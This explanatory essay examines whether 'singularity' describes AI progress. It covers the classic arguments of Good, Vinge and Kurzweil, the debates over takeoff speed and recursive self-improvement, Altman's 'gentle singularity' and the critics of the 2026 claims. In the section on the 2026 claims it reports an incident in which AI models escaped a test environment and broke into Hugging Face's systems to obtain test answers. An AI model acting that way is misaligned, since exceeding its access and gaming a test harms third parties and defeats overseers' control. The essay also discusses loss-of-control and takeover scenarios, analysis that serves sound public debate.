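# Does "singularity" fit AI progress, and what slows AI agents down?

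## What "singularity", "takeoff" and "self-improvement" mean

A technological singularity is a point at which machines smarter than people make technological progress too fast or too strange to predict. In a stricter sense, taken from mathematics, it means growth that would become infinite at a finite date. For decades, mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists discussed the idea. Leaders of AI companies have since adopted it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has written of a "gentle singularity". Critics say that AI progress is gradual and that practical obstacles hold it back.

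The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, or about something else. Progress can be gradual and still finish within three years. It can accelerate for a long time without becoming a runaway process. A machine can do one part of a job ten times faster while the whole job gets about 50% faster.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest and shortest of the arguments comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow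 and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations omit that condition.

Good assumes a lot when he writes "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better machine, the new one may be only slightly better, or the work may take a long time. If each generation gains only half as much as the one before it, the total gain can never exceed twice the first. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this counts against his forecasting more than his argument, which is conditional and contains no date.

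In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's argument and focused on its consequences. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that person and machine form a single superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and Vinge argued that existing models of the future would be useless from then on. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

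This is a claim about knowledge, and its strong form is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's next move without playing at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict a single move can still predict who will win. Vinge did not hold to the strong form himself. He discussed what a world after the singularity might be like, including human extinction, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the very powerful machines already built would never become superhumanly intelligent.

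With the inventor Ray Kurzweil the singularity became a point on a chart. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology progresses exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he derived his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. It is easy to reproduce. Let the first decade run at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, the third at eight times, and so on; ten decades then come to 20,460 years' worth. (A smooth curve with the same doubling time gives nearer 15,000. The choice of method moves the answer by a quarter or so and leaves the point intact.)

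Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He put it at around 2045. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his calculation, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the date seems to rest largely on an extrapolation of computer hardware trends and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

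Good described a mechanism, Vinge a limit on prediction, and Kurzweil a trend with a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted them similarly in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and noted that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people. That forecaster claims to predict beyond the limit Vinge described, and also assumes that smarter designers would not change the pace of the trend, which Good denied.

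The speed-up can also happen without the mechanism. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human brains and the world economy doubles every few months. This is an economic explosion but not an intelligence explosion, because no mind in the model is smarter than an existing human.

### Exponential growth, and growth that reaches infinity

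*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The textbook example is a constant divided by a number that shrinks to zero. Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every 12 months is still finite at every date.

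Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, each half as long as the last, then infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. The table shows when each doubling is complete, in months from the start. It also includes an intermediate case, in which doubling times shrink more gradually (12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, so that the nth doubling takes 12/n months).

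| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each takes half as long as the last | The nth takes 12/n months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 23.25 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 240 | 23.99998 | 43.2 |

The formula size = 24 / (24 − t), where t is the number of months since the start, fits every point of the halving case. At month 24 the denominator is zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Mathematicians call the curve hyperbolic. Even if each doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before, starting from 12 months, the endless series of doublings still fits into 120 months.

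The 12/n case is the one to watch. Its growth is faster than exponential, its doubling times fall without limit, and yet it never reaches infinity, because the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … has no upper bound. Kurzweil's own data on computing look more like this than like the halving case. He found that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001, and he described the pattern as exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. That is very fast, and finite at every date. Kurzweil grants as much: growth rates in his account stay finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective" and only look vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds. (He also thought that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no knee. Change the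 scale of the vertical axis and the apparent bend moves somewhere else.)

A singularity is also hard to identify from data, as the second row of the table shows. After two doublings, the halving case and the 12/n case are at the same month, so nobody could yet tell them apart, though the halving case reaches infinity six months later and the 12/n case never does. A shortening doubling time is good evidence of acceleration, but concluding anything more requires a long series of shortening doubling times or a convincing account of the mechanism. Since nothing physical becomes infinite, a formula that predicts infinity has left something out, such as energy, chips or the time that experiments take. It can still indicate that growth would continue until one of those limits stopped it.

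### Self-improvement and takeoff

Good's mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the strict sense, this means that AI does the research that produces its successor, without human direction. Many people use the term more loosely, for AI that assists human researchers, and a loose enough definition would include engineers' first use of computers to design computers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observes that the term has become tied to AI systems' growing capacity to write code without supervision, and asks what the "self" refers to. The "self" is a company when a model writes the code but people choose the experiments, judge the results and decide what to train next.

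A loop with no people in it could still take several forms. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, in which AI improves the programs and methods that produce AI, from a loop that improves chip designs and one that produces more chips. The software loop will probably come first, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. An explosion might need only software, or better chips as well, or all three loops. We would need measurements to know whether any of these loops gains enough from each round to keep itself going, because Good's argument does not settle that.

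Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long a takeoff lasts, while "continuous" means it has no jumps. People often confuse these two properties.

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, which he also calls a hard takeoff. In his 2013 scenario, the first AI that can use its intelligence to make worthwhile improvements to itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more computing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the easy improvements run out, it is smart enough to solve hard problems in biology. It e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery and then faster processors. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a view he cautiously attributed to Hanson, in which no single AI matters much in an economy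 of billions of people, AI takes over intellectual work gradually, and growth rises smoothly to a higher rate. Even in that scenario, the world economy eventually takes between a month and a year to double.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, proposed a test that one could check against statistics. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his prediction: world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. That is a slow takeoff. If the one-year doubling comes with no four-year doubling before it, the takeoff is fast. (Christiano still gave the fast version a probability of about a third.)

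World output has usually grown by roughly 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore begins with the world economy growing about six times as fast as usual, and his definition allows the one-year doubling to follow directly after the four-year one. Because the definition is based on output, it also depends on how quickly businesses put AI to use. A laboratory could own a vastly superhuman system while world output barely moved. If output then jumped, Christiano's test would count the takeoff as fast, even if the technology itself had improved smoothly.

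Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measured capability instead in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The end point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the companion post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* allows it to consist of many systems working together. Davidson's model centres on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms that use it. More effective compute gives more capable AI, which then does a larger share of the research that increases effective compute. Progress in the model is continuous and needs no single breakthrough. Even so, Davidson's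 central estimate for getting from 20% to full automation is about three years, with perhaps one to twelve months more until AI far surpasses people at nearly everything.

If the share of cognitive work that AI could do rose steadily from a fifth to all of it over three years, it would grow by a little over two percentage points a month. Progress would be gradual from month to month, but a student who began a four-year degree at the start of that period would graduate a year after AI could do all cognitive work.

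A case from physics also shows that smooth growth can be fast. Yudkowsky describes the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each generation of neutrons in Enrico Fermi's pile was 1.0006 times the size of the one before. Because a small share of neutrons emerge late, the reaction doubled only about every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, or some fourteen doublings, before he shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and gone through fourteen doublings in 1.4 seconds. Growth is smooth in both cases, but a person at the controls has time to intervene only in the slower one. Yudkowsky adds that uranium is not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy, but the distinction between smooth and slow growth doesn't depend on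 an analogy.

The term "slow takeoff" can also mislead, because people who expect one often predict larger effects from AI in the near future than people who expect a fast takeoff. If a gradual path and a sudden path reach the same level of AI on the same date, AI is more capable at every earlier moment on the gradual path.

### Agents, training and scores

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. The agent's language model reads the goal, chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never detects its mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without error in only about 37% of attempts, so success on long tasks depends heavily on whether the agent can detect them.

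In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. A task is verifiable if a program can check the result automatically, as when code must pass a set of tests or a sum must match a known answer. Judging whether a research question was worth asking is not a verifiable task. AI developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Salvaggio credits it with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

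The time horizon is a measure associated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. A 50% horizon of two hours means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may take ten minutes or a whole night. The same system's 80% horizon is shorter, because it reaches the higher success rate only on easier tasks.

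A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model, so that people can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Unlike hours or dollars, the units of these scores have no natural meaning. A steady yearly rise in the score therefore doesn't by itself show that the usefulness of the models, or the difficulty of what they can do, rose steadily too.

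### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much a computer gains when only part of its workload runs faster. His rule applies to any process in which the parts have to wait for one another. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days in which coding fills 40. An AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it now takes 4 days. The other 60 days (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing with users, waiting for approval) are as long as before. The project takes 64 days, and 100/64 is 1.56. A tenfold gain in coding has made the project 1.56 times faster. With instant coding the figure would be 1.67, and no further progress in coding could raise it. Had the team instead kept the tenfold gain and also found a way to do the remaining work twice as fast, the project would take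 34 days and run 2.9 times faster.

Amdahl's law holds the mix of work fixed, but in practice people change it. When code becomes easier to produce, they write more of it, try designs they would not have bothered with, or replace a slow step with a quick program. A team that reorganises its work in this way may therefore gain more than the formula predicts.

The same arithmetic applies to research on AI itself, and so to the table of doublings. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software takes 12 months, and that 7.2 of those months go on work that no AI can speed up. However capable the systems become, the doubling time can only fall towards 7.2 months. Growth then settles into a faster exponential and no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Any fixed delay in each doubling has this effect, even a week. But if each doubling took only that week, software would still improve about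 a thousandfold in ten weeks. Vinge would certainly call that a singularity, even though it isn't one in the mathematical sense.

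## Sam Altman's "gentle singularity" and the dispute over the word

On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog essay that used the word for something much milder than Vinge had in mind. It began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return.) Altman thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, was close. He also noted that life still looked ordinary, with no robots walking the streets and people still dying of disease. He expected it to go on feeling ordinary, because people are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it, then expect it as a minimum. In his account the singularity "happens bit by bit", and living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

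### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Altman wrote that 2025 had already brought agents that can do "real cognitive work", so his forecast for that year partly described what had already happened. He had been more specific in his February post "Three Observations". There, Altman (2025) imagined a software agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas, and would be surprisingly bad at some things.

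Events have come fairly close to that description, and the forecast for 2025 was right about programming, the one field the essay named. *AI singularity explained* (2026), an article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that METR's 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes for a model of March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. Twelve hours is a day and a half of work, but a model succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time, which would be too unreliable for an engineer. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products.

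Altman predicted that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. After the proof passed its check, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune, "It is a big day." In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) describes as one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported it.

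The Jacobian result alone fulfills the forecast, since a counterexample that eluded mathematicians for decades is a novel insight by any ordinary standard. However, people and a model found it together, in a field where experts can check an answer line by line. Altman did not say which fields he meant. His forecast for 2027 can't be proved wrong, because he said only that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive.

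### The feedback loops

Altman named several feedback loops to support the claim that AI progress feeds on itself, which a list of achievements does not show. Some of these loops are much further along than others.

The first is research. Altman wrote that scientists already told OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and that progress would obviously be different if AI allowed researchers to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". By Amdahl's law, to finish ten years of research in one year, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it takes now, even if it did its share instantly. To finish in a month, it would have to take over more than 99%.

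Altman conceded that AI tools helping people build better AI systems "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code", but he called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". A week later, Fortune (2025) suggested he might be right about the takeoff, citing new research on AI that modifies and improves its own code.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the productivity figure, asking why scientists' wages haven't doubled or tripled if their output has. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), put the question to one of OpenAI's own models, which listed reasons why pay lags behind output by years, such as fixed contracts and institutional pay scales. That answer is fair, so flat wages are only weak evidence against the figure, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence too.

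The second loop is capital. AI earns money that pays for more computing infrastructure, and the infrastructure runs better AI. Altman wrote in "Three Observations" that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If each step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three steps a thousand times, so the loop, left to itself, would slow down.

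As counterpoints, he observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the economic value of each further step rises faster than exponentially. Continued investment depends on the second observation. If each step costs ten times as much as the one before, investors will eventually stop if it brings in only five times as much, but have no reason to stop if it brings in twenty times as much. Altman gave no figures for the value of a step, so his conclusion that exponentially growing investment need not end soon rests on an assertion.

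Chips and data centres form the third loop. In September 2025 Altman set out a plan for a "factory" able to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and said that it would take years and require innovation at every level from chips to robotics. People would build the factory, at least at first, so it would start as a very large investment and become a loop only later. *The Gentle Singularity* goes further and describes possible data centres that can "in some sense" build other data centres, until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of electricity. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for some 29,000 queries. This electricity cost sets a floor on the price of a query, and the floor would drop only if queries used less energy or energy became cheaper.

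The robot loop has not begun. People would make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots would then dig the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. How fast their number grows depends on how long they take to double it. If a million robots take a year to build another million, and all of them keep building at that rate, there will be about a billion after ten years. If each doubling takes five years, there will be four million. The essay doesn't estimate the doubling time or how many people would still need to work alongside the robots.

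So when Altman announced the takeoff, two of the loops, research and capital, were running. Both depended on people, because researchers decided what to try and investors decided what to fund.

### Which definitions the essay meets

| Sense of the word | What it requires | What Altman wrote | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical singularity | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date | Progress is exponential, "one smooth curve" | No |
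| Vinge's limit on prediction | Minds smarter than ours make the future unreadable | In the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes | Hardly |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Machines better than people at designing machines set off a runaway series | Such loops may come | Not yet |
| Recursive self-improvement, strict | AI produces its successor without human direction | This has not happened | No |
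| Recursive self-improvement, loose | AI helps people to build better AI | The tools already do this | Yes |
| Kurzweil's transformation | Change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life | Gradual changes will add up over decades | Not yet |
| Takeoff as Davidson measures it | AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work | The takeoff has started (no share given) | Unclear |

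Only the loose sense of self-improvement, the least demanding in the table, clearly fits. The entry for Vinge is a little harsh, because Altman also wrote that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. Still, he expects daily life to go on much as before and people to adapt to "almost anything", so he is predicting with some confidence what lies beyond Vinge's wall.

Altman's description of exponential progress also conflicts with the essay's claim that a takeoff has started. He wrote that such progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true at every point on the curve: a quantity that doubles every year will grow by 1,023 times its present size over the next ten years, and grew by slightly less than its present size over the past ten. A smooth exponential therefore has no "knee" or other point where a takeoff starts. If something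 changed around 2025, the curve is not one smooth exponential, and if nothing did, it is hard to see what horizon humanity has passed.

### The claims of 2026

Several industry leaders took up the word the following year. On 20 May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, having said much the same in January. Three days later, Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he added that he was thinking about what comes next for the first time in more than a decade.

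Hassabis put the singularity in the future, since foothills come before the mountain, whereas Altman said people were already living in it. Altman had earlier said that the takeoff had started, so his position had changed too, but his timetable for superhuman AI had not obviously moved. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026) notes his 2025 prediction that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. On that schedule, the singularity began up to four years before the machines that are supposed to cause it. The same article reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2026.

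The leaders' actions are perhaps better evidence of what they believe than their words. In August Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and concentrate on the future of AGI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several other researchers to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes these moves as the clearest institutional sign yet that the people who build AI see something extraordinary coming. The moves at least show that the leaders are sincere, though Dean's also shows that he thinks research has yet to be automated.

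The pace of new releases looks like harder evidence. Shivam cites dates that Forbes compiled. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next frontier model, and 73 days to reach the one after that. Each gap was about two-fifths as long as the one before. Had this continued, the next gaps would have been about 29, 12 and 5 days, and an endless series of releases would have fitted into seven weeks. This is the pattern that leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it held for three terms. The average gap in 2026 was about 60 days. (A company also decides for itself when to call something a new model, as Shivam points out, so shorter gaps need not mean larger gains.)

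Altman spoke just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman, because AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a research and advisory firm, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping would be one part of a singularity, but the other part would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". Jackson's reading fits the facts better, because the models were working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Yet neither Good nor Vinge made independent goals a condition, so a machine that redesigned itself ever faster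 because its owners told it to would still meet Good's definition.

Business Insider also asked other academics, Shivam reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not think even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, since Altman had recently said that AI might handle a "significant fraction" of the research at OpenAI by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Louisville and one of the more alarmed researchers in the field, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued that AI systems do not want anything and that their purposes come from the people who set their objectives. A journalist chose these few academics, so their views may not represent the field, but it is telling that Russell and Yampolskiy rejected the announcement, because both take the danger of superintelligence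 very seriously.

### Objections to "singularity"

Shivam objects that Altman made "a claim about a word". The older meaning set a threshold, a machine improving its successor without human direction, that someone could in principle check. The new meaning has no such threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the transformation begins while people are in charge and life seems normal, each new ability can serve as another sign that it has arrived. In The Atlantic, Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel gave the word yet another sense, in which human choices and incentives drive the upheaval.

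The charge that Altman changed the meaning of "singularity" needs some qualification, because the oldest use of the word was already broad. The mathematician John von Neumann, who died eight years before Good published his paper, remarked that the speed at which technology was changing people's lives gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. His remark, which *Is This the Singularity?* quotes, does not require a superhuman machine. But von Neumann added that beyond this point human affairs "as we know them, could not continue", whereas Altman uses the word for rapid change without that discontinuity.

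In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, writes that as far as he knows, none of the executives has explained what they mean by the word. He tries several meanings himself and finds that none fits. People have not merged with machines, the future is no harder to predict than before, and no system surpasses every human expert at everything, as Good's machine would. Technology has also not escaped human control, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to."

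Most of this is right, but the last point is weaker than it looks, because Marcus adds that greed is the main reason people don't shut the technology off. If everyone could stop a technology but nobody will, it is under control only in a limited sense. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the same situation as a coordination failure in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

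Marcus also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This counts against the claim that AI can already do those people's jobs, but it is weak evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. That field employs very few people and could accelerate even while customer-service departments kept hiring.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was more dismissive. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), he called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI speculative and "made up". In March he had said that AGI had, in effect, already been achieved. These remarks are compatible, because someone can believe that machines have reached human level and still reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Huang's position also suggests that commercial motive doesn't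 explain the whole dispute. Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer", as the newsletter Faster, Please notes in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), but Huang earns at least as much from enthusiasm about AI and still dismissed talk of the singularity.

In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer judges technological progress by how much it changes physical life. In 1900, 100 of every 1,000 American infants died before their first birthday. By 1970 the number was about 20, and it is now a little under 6, only two lower than thirty years ago. The decline has also slowed in percentage terms, so the small recent drop is not just a result of starting closer to zero. The death rate halved about every thirty years between 1900 and 1970, but fell by only roughly a quarter in the last thirty. The digital age has not transformed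 this part of life. But the figures end in 2024, before capable agents existed, so they are too early to be good evidence about AI. They also measure effects on the world, which can lag far behind what a lab's AI systems can do.

### Objections to "gentle"

Mowshowitz accepts the loops and is willing to grant that a takeoff has started, but he rejects Altman's reassurance. He argues that the world still looking normal proves nothing, because "being close to building something is not going to make the world look weird"; the strangeness comes once it is built. He also considers loving families and swimming in lakes a very low bar for continuity, since people did both in 1000 BCE.

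Altman reasoned that people found new work after the industrial revolution and would do so again. Mowshowitz's main objection is that earlier machines were tools, which left people as the most capable agents. If AI is better than people at everything, he argues, it will be better at the new jobs too. He compares this to chess, where people at first beat computers and then computers beat people. For a while, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. He adds that people cannot adapt to changes that kill them.

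Altman acknowledged "serious challenges". He proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. Mowshowitz objects that the first step restates the problem without offering a method for solving it. He also sees a tension between the steps, because if every system acts on what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear who decides what that is and how much freedom is left to the individual users the second step is supposed to empower. Altman left those questions for society to discuss, and said the discussion should start soon. This gap is serious because the case for a gentle singularity assumes that people will be able to survive and correct mistakes.

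The statistician Nate Silver expects the upheaval to be political as well, with "profound and unpredictable" effects. One of his readers complained that a writer who predicts such effects should name some. The complaint is reasonable, although Altman had named an obvious candidate, "whole classes of jobs going away".

### The black hole

The best defence of Altman's language comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared the moment to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, yet at that instant "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is like this, normal life is no evidence against it, and we shouldn't expect an unmistakable break.

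The physics supports the comparison up to a point. An observer cannot find the horizon of a large black hole by local measurement, because its location depends on what happens later. But the singularity is at the centre, where the equations stop working, and tidal forces would tear a traveller apart on the way there. Bostrom's comparison can therefore support Altman's 2025 statement that humanity had passed the event horizon, but not his 2026 statement that humanity is in the singularity, because nobody could get there without noticing.

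Even the earlier statement is strong, since passing a horizon means there is no way back. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI development, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. The signatories evidently thought slowing down was still possible. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said today's systems do not keep learning as they work, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

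A more modest defence drops the idea of a horizon but keeps that of accelerating progress. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week quotes, grants that a "gentler singularity" may be under way, in which AI steadily reshapes work and research, but finds no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. On this reading, the acceleration is real but "singularity" is a poor name for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, didn't use the word in November 2026 when he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the result. This is more alarming than anything in *The Gentle Singularity*, and events can also prove it wrong.

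### What each usage predicts

If the singularity is a series of wonders that become routine, AI abilities will keep improving and people will keep adjusting. In that case, there is time to see what happens and respond, and the natural policies are the ones in Altman's second step, wide access and a social contract that changes gradually.

A singularity in Good's sense, by contrast, would speed up research sharply as people stopped taking part in it, possibly before the public saw much of the result. A government that waited for visible effects would then act too late, so it would need to have a way to slow AI development in place beforehand. The 1,100 researchers asked for such a mechanism, which governments might never use. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, responding to Wang, wanted to pause advanced AI development at once and ban superintelligence.

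People who mainly fear a loss of control should expect more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, whether or not research accelerates. Their remedies are containment and supervision. Szczerba suggests that business owners find out what their systems can do unsupervised today and decide what evidence would show that autonomy is growing faster than their controls.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent it. His doubt is understandable, because a system that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous however gradually it was developed. But the amount of warning we get does depend on whether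 there is an explosion. A law to slow AI development that takes two years to pass may be soon enough if the gains shrink from round to round, but it may be useless by then if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

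## Is the self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, estimates the loop's strength in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that, on the best current data, the loop is about five to ten times too weak to sustain itself and even further from running away. The loop sustains itself, in this sense, if AI's own contribution to research keeps progress going at its present percentage rate with no additional researchers or chips. It runs away if progress speeds up under the same conditions.

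According to Smith, who published the essay on his blog, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He wrote this on 27 September, before METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI in its November assessment, so this may be the part of his case that later evidence has weakened most.

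Naam doubts that the self-improvement loop can drive AI progress on its own, but he still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology ever has. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and similarly concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This weakens the loop but doesn't settle whether it can sustain itself. If the next improvement is 10% harder to find but AI has become 20% better at finding improvements, research still speeds up.

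### The baseline model

For his chart of the loop's strength, Naam links to a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). Tom Cunningham of METR led the group, which avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead asks how strong the feedback is. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a July note on the same work, explains that some people use the term for any feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

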